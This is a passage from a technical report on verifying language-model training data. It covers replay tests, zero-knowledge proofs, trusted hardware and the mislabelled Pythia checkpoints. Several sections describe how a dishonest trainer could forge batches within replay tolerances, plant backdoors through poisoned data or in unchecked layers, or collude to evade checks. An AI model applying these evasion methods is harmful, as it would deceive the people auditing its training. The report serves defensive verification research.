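To compute the seed, the prover must know the data before training starts. Reuel and colleagues note that this excludes reinforcement learning, where the training data comes from the model's own attempts at a task. The prover can compute a new seed for each large block of data as it arrives, but the protocol doesn't cover data that the training program itself creates. For a model such as Olmo 3, the protocol could therefore apply to pretraining but not to later reinforcement learning.

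The verifier also needs access to the data, code and weights. Commercial developers may refuse this access, though it isn't an obstacle for open models. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The prover would give the verifier only hashes beforehand. Cryptographic proofs could avoid disclosure altogether, but they are still far too slow for training at this scale.

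If the verifier lacks suitable hardware, the prover could replay the chosen segment and save more frequent checkpoints, which the verifier would test in the same way. The two could repeat this until the remaining segment was short enough for the verifier to replay.

Even a transcript made in good faith can contain errors that complicate a check. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left Pythia 2.8B out of its results because the published checkpoints may not match the data order.

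### The dispute over data forging

Thudi and colleagues demonstrated a way to substitute batches that researchers call data forging. They took a random pool of documents that excluded the ones they wanted to hide, assembled many candidate batches from it, and kept the batch whose update was closest to the recorded one. This gave errors below 10⁻⁴. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a developer who answers a membership test with a transcript containing forged batches, claiming that the disputed text was never in a batch. The formal definition in *zkUnlearner* (2025) allows the substitute batch to differ in size from the original.

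Whether this works depends on the verifier's tolerance. Baluta and colleagues argued that the verifier should accept no error at all, because the same program, seeds and hardware can repeat a calculation exactly. Suliman and colleagues agree that this is possible but consider it unrealistic when the verifier has different hardware. They measured the largest errors from honest replays of a small image classifier on two kinds of graphics processor, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100:

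| Hardware for training and replay | Ordinary settings | Deterministic settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same type | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Different types | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

A verifier who replays on an RTX 4090 and sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ from tests on that machine alone would reject an honest transcript from a V100. A tolerance high enough for every type of hardware would also accept larger errors in a forged transcript.

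The forgeries in their experiments were still easy to detect when the attacker had to replace a whole batch. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than those from honest replay. With bfloat16, a less precise format that is common in language-model training, they were about 100 times larger. When the attacker replaced only one example in a batch of 100, also in bfloat16, some forgeries had errors no larger than the honest ones, although the attack didn't work consistently throughout training. This case is the most relevant to a developer who wants to hide one document. The largest model tested had fewer than six million parameters, so the size of the gap for a modern language model is uncertain.

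*The Measure of Deception* also covers models beyond linear regression and one-layer networks. Under certain assumptions, the volume of data that could imitate an update shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the update. If d − r is 10, reducing the tolerance tenfold makes this volume 100,000 times smaller.

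Another defence is to compute the seed from the dataset. If the prover replaces one document after training, the new dataset gives a different seed, and so a different order for all the other documents. The order test would then show that the checkpoints don't match the declared order, even if the forged update was almost perfect. This defence doesn't work for existing models whose developers chose ordinary seeds, so with those models the verifier still depends on the replay tolerance.

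### Newer attacks on replay

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested how much a dishonest training provider could change a model without failing different checks. At each step, the attacker added some of an update that favoured a chosen wrong answer:

attack update = normal update + λ × targeted update

λ is the strength of the attack, from 0 to 1. The researchers picked 100 test items on which the model only narrowly preferred the right answer, then counted how often the attack changed the answer to the wrong one. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded on 86 per cent of items, both without any check and with a simplified version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test over ten steps. This is unsurprising, because the model did train on the declared data and so memorised it as usual. The experiment didn't include the replay that Choi and colleagues would add for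 suspicious and randomly chosen segments.

A separate test used replay with a limit on the distance between the replayed and reported weights. The attack's success depended heavily on how many steps separated the checkpoints:

| Model | 1 step apart | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classification) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
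| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When two sets of weights are compared by a single distance, a large change in a few weights can be lost among small rounding errors in the rest. Errors also build up over a longer replay, even if the transcript is accurate. This is a concern for anyone replaying Pythia, whose regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

OVIG instead compares the gradients from the replay with those the provider claims. It sets separate limits for different percentiles of the differences, so a few large ones stand out. The limits come from honest runs on several kinds of hardware. The attack never succeeded against this check, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Checking 5 per cent of the intervals with a committee of five verifiers increased the computation required by 14.3 per cent.

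Su and colleagues designed OVIG for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, and they measured its overhead on an update to only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. Pretraining changes every weight, so the overhead may be very different. If a million-step run is divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, checking 25 of them would catch a single altered interval only 5 per cent of the time. To discourage cheating, the provider pays a deposit and loses it if a check fails. The deposit has to reflect what the provider could gain by cheating, which is hard to estimate for a hidden backdoor.

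In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose checking every step during training. To save time, the verifier retrains only the model's last layer or layers on the declared batch and compares those weights with the prover's. In tests on instruction-following models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, this detected backdoors when 10 per cent of a batch was poisoned, and took about a third as long as training.

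The 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments would make up about 10 per cent of a four-million-token batch if they were all packed into it, but spreading them over 250 batches would reduce their share of each to 0.04 per cent, far less than Seddik and colleagues tested. The comparison also covers only the layers that the verifier retrains, so a prover who knew which layers those were could presumably put a malicious edit in the others. Checking more layers reduces this risk but takes more computation.

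### Replay without a tolerance

Small changes can go undetected within a tolerance, so one remedy is to make replay exact. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a 1.6-billion-parameter language model from their company, Gensyn. Because computers round, the order of addition can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. Gensyn's software fixes the order of addition in every sum, the rounding rules, the treatment of numbers very close to zero and the source of random numbers. It also lets one machine repeat, in sequence, what the whole cluster did in parallel.

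Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card, a laptop processor or an Apple computer and should get the same hash. If the developer had added even one undeclared document to that step, the hash would almost certainly differ. Because the hashes should match exactly, the auditor doesn't need to choose a tolerance. A forger would have to find another batch that gives an identical update, which Suliman and colleagues suspect is computationally infeasible.

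The main drawback is speed. Donaghy and colleagues say exact training takes about five times as long as ordinary training, not counting the time to compute the hashes. On the full cluster, ordinary software processed 1.14 million tokens a second. The exact version, with a hash at every step, processed 169,400, which made it 6.7 times slower. It got part of that speed by using less precise 8-bit numbers, and after 400 billion tokens the model's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a similar model trained the usual way.

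Exact replay also doesn't help an auditor choose which steps to check. At the reported speed, the 27.8 days of training would have covered roughly 86,000 steps. If one step had been altered, an auditor who replayed 1,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. Checking every step would take at least as many calculations as the original run, but each volunteer would need to do only a small share.

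## Suspected and corrected data labels in the Pythia models

Researchers have used the order test and segment replay on a real model whose data label appears to be wrong. EleutherAI added "-deduped" to the names of the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. It published the data order and 154 checkpoints for each run: the initial weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The label on one model is in serious doubt, EleutherAI has corrected the labels on two others, and several repositories have contained the wrong checkpoints.

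### How the doubt arose

The disputed model is EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023). According to the repository's commit history, its weights were uploaded on 3 April 2023, and the repository's tags list the deduplicated Pile as the training data.

In an early sign of trouble, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left out Pythia 2.8B in June 2024 because of a possible mismatch with the data order. This was probably the deduplicated model, because the paper's chart for the 6.9-billion-parameter model marks the end of the first pass through the data, and only the deduplicated runs completed that pass.

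Kuditipudi and colleagues identified the model by name in October 2025. They were checking that their order test worked on models of known origin, not investigating this model's label, and found that it matched the wrong order.

| Model | p-value for the standard order | p-value for the deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b-deduped | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
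| pythia-2.8b | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |

The "v0" model dates from before EleutherAI retrained the suite, and its test result agrees with its label. For the disputed model, the researchers also tested separately for each of the two passes through the deduplicated Pile and found no evidence of either.

A p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ rules out chance, even though the correlation is only about 0.05. But the test can't determine how the error happened. EleutherAI may have trained the model on the wrong file, or trained a deduplicated model correctly and uploaded another run's weights under its name.

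### Replaying the start of training

The undated blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* tested the suspicion in another way. It compared two training runs, one on the standard Pile and one on the deduplicated Pile, both started from the published checkpoint 0 so that the initial weights were identical. If the label was right, the deduplicated run should have ended closer to EleutherAI's published checkpoint.

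The author measured closeness with the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which has a maximum of 1, and with the straight-line (L2) distance between them. In the closest pair of runs, the standard Pile gave a cosine of 0.999994 and a distance of 2.36, while the deduplicated Pile gave 0.999992 and 2.63. A distance of 2.36 is about a third of 1 per cent of the weight vector's length.

Neither dataset reproduced the checkpoint exactly, partly because the author had fewer processors. EleutherAI trained the model on 64 A100 processors, which handled each batch of 1,024 training instances in one round. With 8 or 16 processors, the author had to use gradient accumulation, in which each processor works through several small groups of instances and adds up their gradients before the program updates the weights. This changes the order in which the gradients are added, which changes the rounding.

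| Processors | Instances per group | Rounds per batch | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40, newer software | 8 | 16 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |

The author concluded that the number of accumulation rounds mattered most, but in the last row, halving the rounds from 16 to 8 without adding processors barely changed the distance. Doubling the number of processors reduced it from 2.72 to 2.36. The number of processors may therefore matter as much as the number of rounds. The author took the rounding explanation from Claude, an AI model, and didn't test it separately.

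### Why the direction of the gap matters

The hardware had a larger effect than the choice of dataset. Switching from 32 rounds on 8 processors to 8 rounds on 16 brought the standard run 1.39 closer to the published checkpoint, about five times the 0.27 gap between the two datasets in the closest pair. The deduplicated run on 16 processors was even closer to the checkpoint than the standard run on 8. An auditor who had run only the deduplicated Pile would have found a small distance and might have accepted the label.

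The datasets can be meaningfully compared only between runs with the same equipment and settings, where the extra rounding error should affect both in much the same way. In all five such pairs, the standard Pile came closer, by 0.18 to 0.32. Changing the software version moved the distances by no more than 0.02, and changing the type of attention calculation had no visible effect, so small technical differences don't seem large enough to explain the gap. However, the author doesn't report repeating any run with identical settings, which would have measured the random variation directly.

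The replay setup might still have favoured the standard Pile for some unknown reason. To check this, the author replayed the first 1,000 steps of pythia-70m-deduped, whose label nobody had questioned. This time the deduplicated Pile came closer:

| Step | Distance, deduplicated Pile | Distance, standard Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 |

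This control makes a general bias towards the standard Pile unlikely. It also shows that a replay drifts quickly even on what is presumably the right data, with the cosine falling to 0.933 by step 1,000. A fixed tolerance suited to the first hundred steps would have rejected a correctly labelled run by step 1,000.

A further experiment, in which the author trained the 70M model for 128 steps on the deduplicated Pile in three different orders, is harder to interpret. The first two orders, with and without an extra shuffle of the preshuffled file, gave almost equal distances of 3.89 and 3.93. At most one of these can be the original order, so the replay barely distinguished the right batches from the wrong ones. The third order, a fresh shuffle of the original documents, gave 5.14, slightly worse than the standard Pile. The distance therefore seems to depend on some aspect of how the data was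 prepared, and is weak evidence about the exact order.

The author also compared the disputed model with the v0 models. At the end of training, its cosine similarity was 0.456 with the standard v0 model and 0.418 with the deduplicated one. This difference again favours the standard Pile, but the author calls the signal extremely noisy. At step 64,000, for example, the two v0 models were closer to each other than either was to the disputed model, even though they were trained on different data.

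The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which is fair for the replay alone. The author doesn't report how many steps the 2.8-billion-parameter replays lasted, and ran no control with a model known to have trained on the standard Pile. The order test is much stronger evidence because it found traces of one specific random order in the finished weights. Together, the two results make it very likely that the weights in the repository came from a run on the standard Pile. Two people at EleutherAI helped with the replay, and one confirmed which software the original run had used, but the post doesn't include EleutherAI's view of the label.

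### Copied and corrupt checkpoints

Before starting the replay, the author had to find a sound copy of checkpoint 0. EleutherAI had published the 2.8-billion-parameter models in five generations of repositories, and three had faults.

| Generation | Names | Condition of the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pythia-2.7b and its deduplicated version | No noticeable faults |
| 2 | pythia-2.8b-v0 and its deduplicated version | Identical to generation 1 |
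| 3 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b and its deduplicated version | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 |
| 4 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 and its deduplicated version | The deduplicated version is sound; in the standard one, all the checkpoints are the same |
| 5 | pythia-2.8b and pythia-2.8b-deduped | The deduplicated version is sound; the standard one contains two kinds of copy |

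"Sound" here means only that the checkpoints form a plausible training run, because the deduplicated models in generations 4 and 5 have the disputed data label.

In generation 4, the repeated standard checkpoint is almost identical to the deduplicated model's final checkpoint, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The v0 standard and deduplicated models have a similarity of only about 0.45. Even the disputed model and the standard v0 model, which probably trained on the same data, had a similarity of only 0.456 at the end of training. Two separate runs are therefore unlikely to reach 0.99, so the repeated checkpoint and the deduplicated model's final checkpoint probably come from the same run.

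Generation 5 contains the models that most people download. In the standard repository, "pytorch_model.bin" and "model.safetensors" have the same fault as generation 4. A third set of files, with the weights split into several parts, contains a copy of the deduplicated model at each step. Automatic conversion may have spread the first fault, since changing a file's format preserves its weights and the file history of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* lists a conversion bot as the source of the safetensors version.

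Anyone who compared these two models to study the effect of deduplication would have been comparing nearly identical weights, and could easily have concluded that deduplication makes no difference. The v0 pair is a better choice for this comparison, since the order test confirmed the label of its deduplicated model and the author found no faults in either repository. The copying also means that the order test's result for pythia-2.8b, in the earlier table, may not be independent of the result for the disputed model, which would explain why the two p-values are so close.

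A postscript to the blog post reports that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. Repairing them won't settle whether the disputed model is labeled correctly, because its checkpoints aren't corrupt.

### The 14M and 31M models

EleutherAI has confirmed a different labelling error in its two smallest Pythia models. It added these models after the original suite, in November 2023 according to a changelog copied by ecosyste.ms. According to a note on the card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, the repository with the standard name held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026. EleutherAI moved that model to pythia-14m-deduped and replaced it with one trained on the standard Pile. The card for *Pythia-31M* has a similar note.

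The correction is incomplete. The card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* still describes the model as having no version trained on the standard Pile, which contradicts the other card. An unchanged script that loads "pythia-14m" by name also now loads a different model than it did before the correction.

The error affected the PolyPythias seed study, which compared the existing Pythia model, used as seed 0, with nine new runs at each of five sizes. An informal analysis, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, traced the archived evaluations for seed 0 to commits 0fa9ea4 for the 14M model and 299b50d for the 31M model. Both commits are now in the history of the deduplicated repositories. Consistent with this, EleutherAI's collection of the seed models lists the relocated 14M and 31M models alongside the new seeds.

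Seeds 1 to 9 trained on the standard Pile, so comparing them with seed 0 at these two sizes mixes the effects of the seed and of removing duplicates. Comparisons among seeds 1 to 9 don't have this problem. The analysis recommends repeating the affected comparisons with the new standard models, or keeping the old ones and disclosing the difference. It doesn't estimate how much the published results would change.

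This error was traceable only because the evaluation files recorded exact commits. The same analysis found that 27 evaluation files for pythia-70m-deduped record only a branch. If EleutherAI had replaced that model's weights, those files would not show which version produced the scores.

### Checks that would have caught the errors on release day

| Error | Check | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
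| Apparent wrong label on pythia-2.8b-deduped | Order test against both published orders | The final weights and 6.4 million tokens of training text |
| Deduplicated 14M and 31M models under standard names | Short replay on both datasets | Checkpoint 0, an early checkpoint and the original settings |
| The same weights under many step labels | Comparison of file hashes | The SHA-256 values for each checkpoint |
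| Standard weights almost identical to deduplicated ones | Numerical comparison of the weights | Both models' final checkpoints |
| Different datasets in one seed comparison | Comparison of dataset hashes across the runs | A dataset hash recorded with each run |

The order test would have needed about as much computation as two of the run's 143,000 training steps, even with a reference model of the same size. It only has to compute losses on 6.4 million tokens, or about three training batches. Nobody had published this test by April 2023, but EleutherAI could have replayed the first few steps on its original 64 processors and avoided most of the differences that made the later replay's results less clear.

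Replay is the safer choice for the 14M and 31M models, because smaller models retain weaker traces of their training order. In the 70M control, the two datasets were clearly distinguishable by step 128, less than 0.1 per cent of a full run. Whether they would become distinguishable as quickly in a 14M model is untested.

Comparing hashes would have exposed the repeated checkpoints without downloading the weights, because Hugging Face's pointer files contain the SHA-256 values and two different training steps should never produce the same file. But files with different hashes can still contain the same weights. For pythia-70m-deduped, the analysis of the PolyPythias error found that the PyTorch files for step 143,000 and the main branch have the same hash, while the safetensors files don't. A later conversion could have caused this difference. Comparing hashes with the deduplicated model would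 also have missed the near-copy in the standard 2.8B repository, so somebody had to compare the weight values directly.

A simpler precaution would cover all the dataset labels. The training program could hash the token file when opening it and save the hash in every checkpoint. A release script could then compare that hash with the one EleutherAI published for the deduplicated Pile's token file, and block the upload of any model whose label didn't match. This would catch an accidental mix-up of files or repositories before anyone downloaded the model.

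## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Outsiders could test the Pythia labels because EleutherAI had published the data and its order. A developer whose data is private needs a way to prove what it trained on without showing anyone the text or relying on someone repeating the training later. Cryptographers have built proofs of training that do this on a small scale, and chip makers sell processors that can sign a record of the programs they run. In a third method, another party repeats the training and a judge settles any disagreement, but that party needs the data.

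### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the private inputs. If the statement is false, the prover has only a negligible chance of passing. For training, the statement is that a declared program, run on a committed dataset and starting from committed weights, produces the released weights.

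Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, divide the work into five stages:

1. The developer publishes the root of a hash tree over the dataset, a hash of the starting weights and a hash of the training settings.
2. The training program draws each batch. It can use a public seed, so that anyone can recompute the choice, or keep the choice secret and prove that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
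3. For each step, the developer proves that the program computed the prediction error, the gradient and the new weights correctly. The proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step.
4. The developer combines the step proofs into one. Each step has to start from the hash on which the previous step ended, so a missing or reordered step breaks the chain.
5. The verifier checks the combined proof against the published hashes and the hash of the released weights.

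The third stage takes most of the computation. Training consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum. Proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the prover claims that the four values of

f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

add up to 9 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover first adds up the two values of y and sends the result as a formula in x, g(x) = 7x + 1. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 9, then picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 36. The prover now sends f(5, y) = 16y + 10. The verifier confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 36, picks another random number, say 3, and gets 58. One direct calculation, f(5, 3) = 58, completes the check.

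A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random number, and the error would carry through to the final calculation. A sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. Real systems pick each random number from around 2²⁵⁴ possibilities. The verifier gets the last value from the prover's commitment to the data, so it never handles the data itself.

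Functions such as exponentials don't reduce easily to sums and products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that, for these functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.

### The largest models so far

Most proofs for language models cover LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Full training is much harder to prove, and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested its system on an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

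| Source | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Full training | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step, with 16 examples in a batch | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 seconds |
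| Akgül and colleagues | A whole LoRA run | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 seconds |

Abbaszadeh and colleagues' proof stays the same size however many training steps it covers. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had earlier introduced a way to combine proofs from different layers and steps without following the order of training.

The results for verifiable fine-tuning look the most practical, but they are hard to interpret. Proving time depends on the model's size, which Xia and colleagues list as not reported. Akgül and colleagues also describe combining 10,000 steps into one epoch, but their larger training set of 200,000 examples would make only about 3,100 batches at the stated batch size of 64.

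Some proofs with similar names need less computation because they prove less. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their method a proof of training, but it proves the score that a committed model gets on text an auditor chooses after the commitment. They estimate that proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method can expose a false claim about a model's performance, but it doesn't prove what data the model was trained on.

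*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has signed. It too leaves out the individual training steps, and offers statistical assurance that the model could not have reached its state without that dataset. Even if this assurance holds, it is evidence only that the dataset was included, since a model could need the hospital's records and still have trained on other data.

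### The cost of proving a pretraining run

OLMo-7B's 2.46 trillion training tokens make about 1.2 billion instances of 2,048 tokens. Suppose the developer could prove each instance in 122 seconds, which is what Liao and colleagues needed for one example with their smallest model, of three billion parameters:

1.2 billion × 122 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 4,600 years

This is the time on one A100 processor; 1,024 of them would take about four and a half years. The real time would be longer, because the calculation leaves out 156 seconds per example for commitments and uses the proving time for LoRA, whereas pretraining changes every weight.

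Proving a LoRA step is about a thousand times slower than running it, according to Xia and colleagues. At that rate, proving the $2.75 million Olmo 3 run would cost nearly $3 billion. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite a much higher estimate for training, about 500,000 times, which would bring the cost to $1.4 trillion. Memory is also a limit, since proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes in total and fitted on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the program handled the layers one at a time.

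Another difficulty is that these proof systems work with whole numbers, while ordinary training uses floating-point numbers and rounds as it goes. The developer therefore proves a whole-number approximation of training, which produces slightly different weights. A model must be trained this way from the start, so nobody can attach such a proof to the existing OLMo or Pythia weights.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to avoid both problems. The developer would commit to the data, architecture and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. An auditor would choose steps to challenge, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the original floating-point calculations match the hashes. To stop the developer from inventing hashes for a run that never happened, the auditor would also install a device that records the traffic between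 machines.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built the system at that scale. They list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The auditor would challenge only a sample of the steps, so a single altered step could go undetected, as it can with segment replay.

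### Processors that sign a record of the run

A trusted execution environment isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor hashes the software at launch and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a statement called an attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's version extends the protection to graphics processors and encrypts the links between them. The graphics processor supplies its own report, which, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), confirms that the processor is a genuine NVIDIA chip running in the protected mode.

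An attestation of the software at launch doesn't identify the training data. The training program has to record that itself:

1. An auditor reads the program's source code and computes the hash that the processor should report.
2. The processor loads the program into protected memory and hashes it.
3. The program generates the starting weights from a public seed, then hashes each corpus file as it reads it.
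4. After the last step, the program hashes the final weights. The processor signs the program's hash together with the hashes of the data, starting weights and final weights.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published corpus and model.

The auditor never needs the text, and the developer doesn't have to repeat any training. But the auditor has to trust the chip maker, which could vouch for a false key, and the firmware, which could report the wrong hash. The auditor also has to read the training program carefully. If the program accepts an extra file or a saved checkpoint while running, the attestation can be genuine even though the program trained on undeclared data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make suitable chips, which is a problem for agreements between countries that don't trust one another's suppliers.

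Researchers have measured only a small computing overhead from trusted hardware during inference, the use of a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The overhead could be larger in training, because the processors must encrypt the gradients they exchange at every step. Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of 3 to 6 per cent during fine-tuning, but they protected only the software that chose and recorded the batches, not the gradients.

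Where protected GPUs aren't available, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model, the random choices and the checking program in a protected CPU. An unprotected GPU does the heavy computation, and the CPU recomputes a random sample of its results. This takes less computation than training entirely inside the protected CPU, but it can miss rare changes to the results.

Researchers have broken several generations of trusted hardware. Namazi and colleagues mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a program's timing or memory use, for example. Other published attacks have recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestations. For a claim about training data, a stolen signing key is worse than a leak of the data, because a developer with the key could sign a record of a training run that never took place. The developer may also own the machines and so be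 able to open them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes memory encryption and authentication as safeguards against some physical attacks, such as probing the connection to memory, but an owner has time to look for other ways to attack the hardware.

### Two trainers and a judge

In refereed re-execution, at least two parties run the same training and publish a hash of the weights after every step. If their final hashes match, a judge accepts the result. If not, the judge finds the first step where the hashes differ and recomputes only the disputed part. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces this arrangement of a weak verifier and competing provers to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s.

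Suppose two trainers disagree after eight steps. The judge finds that their hashes match after steps 4 and 6 but differ after step 7. The dispute is therefore about step 7, and the judge can start from the step 6 weights, which both sides accept. Each comparison halves the range, so a run of half a million steps needs about 19 comparisons. The judge can then search within the disputed step in the same way to find a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and repeat it on a modest computer.

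Honest trainers have to get identical results, or rounding differences would start false disputes. *Verde* (2025) therefore uses a library of reproducible operations. How much reproducibility slows the work depends on the hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that, on eight identical H100 processors, exact repeatability slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, whereas Gensyn's training, which can be reproduced on different kinds of hardware, took about five times as long as usual.

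The judge does little work, but the second trainer repeats the entire run, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. A zero-knowledge proof would still take far more compute by either estimate. Unlike an auditor who replays a few segments, the second trainer checks every step, so even one altered batch would change the final hash.

The result is reliable only if at least one trainer is honest. If both report the same false result, there is no dispute, so the judge never checks the training. *Verde* warns that trainers may share faults, for instance if they rent machines from the same data centre. It also warns that somebody has to pay them for the original work and for answering challenges. A public corpus such as Dolma helps because any sceptic with enough computing power can become the second trainer.

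### What a signature on the model file adds

A publisher can tie model weights to its name by signing the hash of the model file, as it would sign a dataset manifest. Signing takes very little computation and works for models that already exist.

The signed record can also name the training data, but readers have to trust the publisher on that. If EleutherAI had signed pythia-2.8b-deduped on release, the signature would have been valid and the data label would probably still have been wrong. A signature is more useful alongside a proof or attestation, which ends with a hash of the final weights. The signature then shows that the publisher released the file with that hash.

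### Starting weights and other undeclared data

These methods can also miss the omission that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes, in which a developer first trains on undeclared text. If the developer declares the resulting weights as the starting point for a later run, a proof of that run would be valid, an attestation would be genuine, and a second trainer who repeated it from the same file would get the same result. The hash of the starting weights identifies the file the developer used, but can't be used to tell whether the weights in it were random.

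The verifier can close this gap in pretraining by requiring the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a standard random generator. If the seed is public, the verifier can regenerate the weights and check their hash, which takes very little computation compared with training. If the developer keeps the starting weights secret, the proof must also cover the generator.

This remedy doesn't work for fine-tuning, because the starting weights are supposed to come from earlier training. Liao and colleagues initialize the small LoRA matrices randomly but keep the original model fixed and hidden. Akgül and colleagues publish a hash of the starting model. Neither proof covers the pretraining data.

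Even with random starting weights, undeclared data can enter in other ways:

| Method | How undeclared data could still affect the weights |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared program reads another input, or the proof allows too much error |
| Hardware attestation | The measured program reads another input, or someone has broken the chip or stolen its key |
| Refereed re-execution | The declared program reads another input, or all the trainers collude |
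| Signature alone | The publisher trains on anything and signs a false description |

The other input might be a second model whose predictions the program trains the new model to imitate. The second model's training data would then influence the new weights without appearing in the declared corpus. A verifier has to read the program to rule this out.

Akgül and colleagues accept each updated weight within a tolerance, which is 0.003 or more at their default settings. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a common choice for LoRA, a normal step usually moves a weight by no more than about 0.0001. So the rule, taken literally, would let a developer replace the whole update with a different one. The actual program may be stricter than this description. It rejected altered learning rates and optimiser settings, but the paper reports no test with small malicious changes to the weights.

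The proof shows that training used only data from the committed dataset, but it doesn't show what that dataset contains. If the dataset is public, the verifier can compare its hash-tree root with the one in the proof. If it is private, someone the verifier trusts has to inspect the data and sign the root, and any text the inspector overlooks becomes part of the declared dataset.

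## What open releases and disclosure laws let outsiders check

Cryptographic proofs are still too slow for pretraining, so what outsiders can check depends mainly on which files a developer releases. The most important are the corpus, hashes of its files, the batch order, intermediate checkpoints, the optimiser states saved with them, and the data for later training stages.

An optimiser state is the training program's running record of past gradients. The usual optimisers keep two averages for every weight and use them to decide the next step. A typical rule for one of them is

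new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current gradient

A checker who has the weights from step 50,000 but not the averages has to start the averages at zero. After 50 steps, the missing average would have contributed only about 0.5 per cent of the new one, but each of those 50 updates to the weights will have been slightly different. Training begins with the averages at zero, so a replay from the initial weights avoids this problem.

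### Four releases compared

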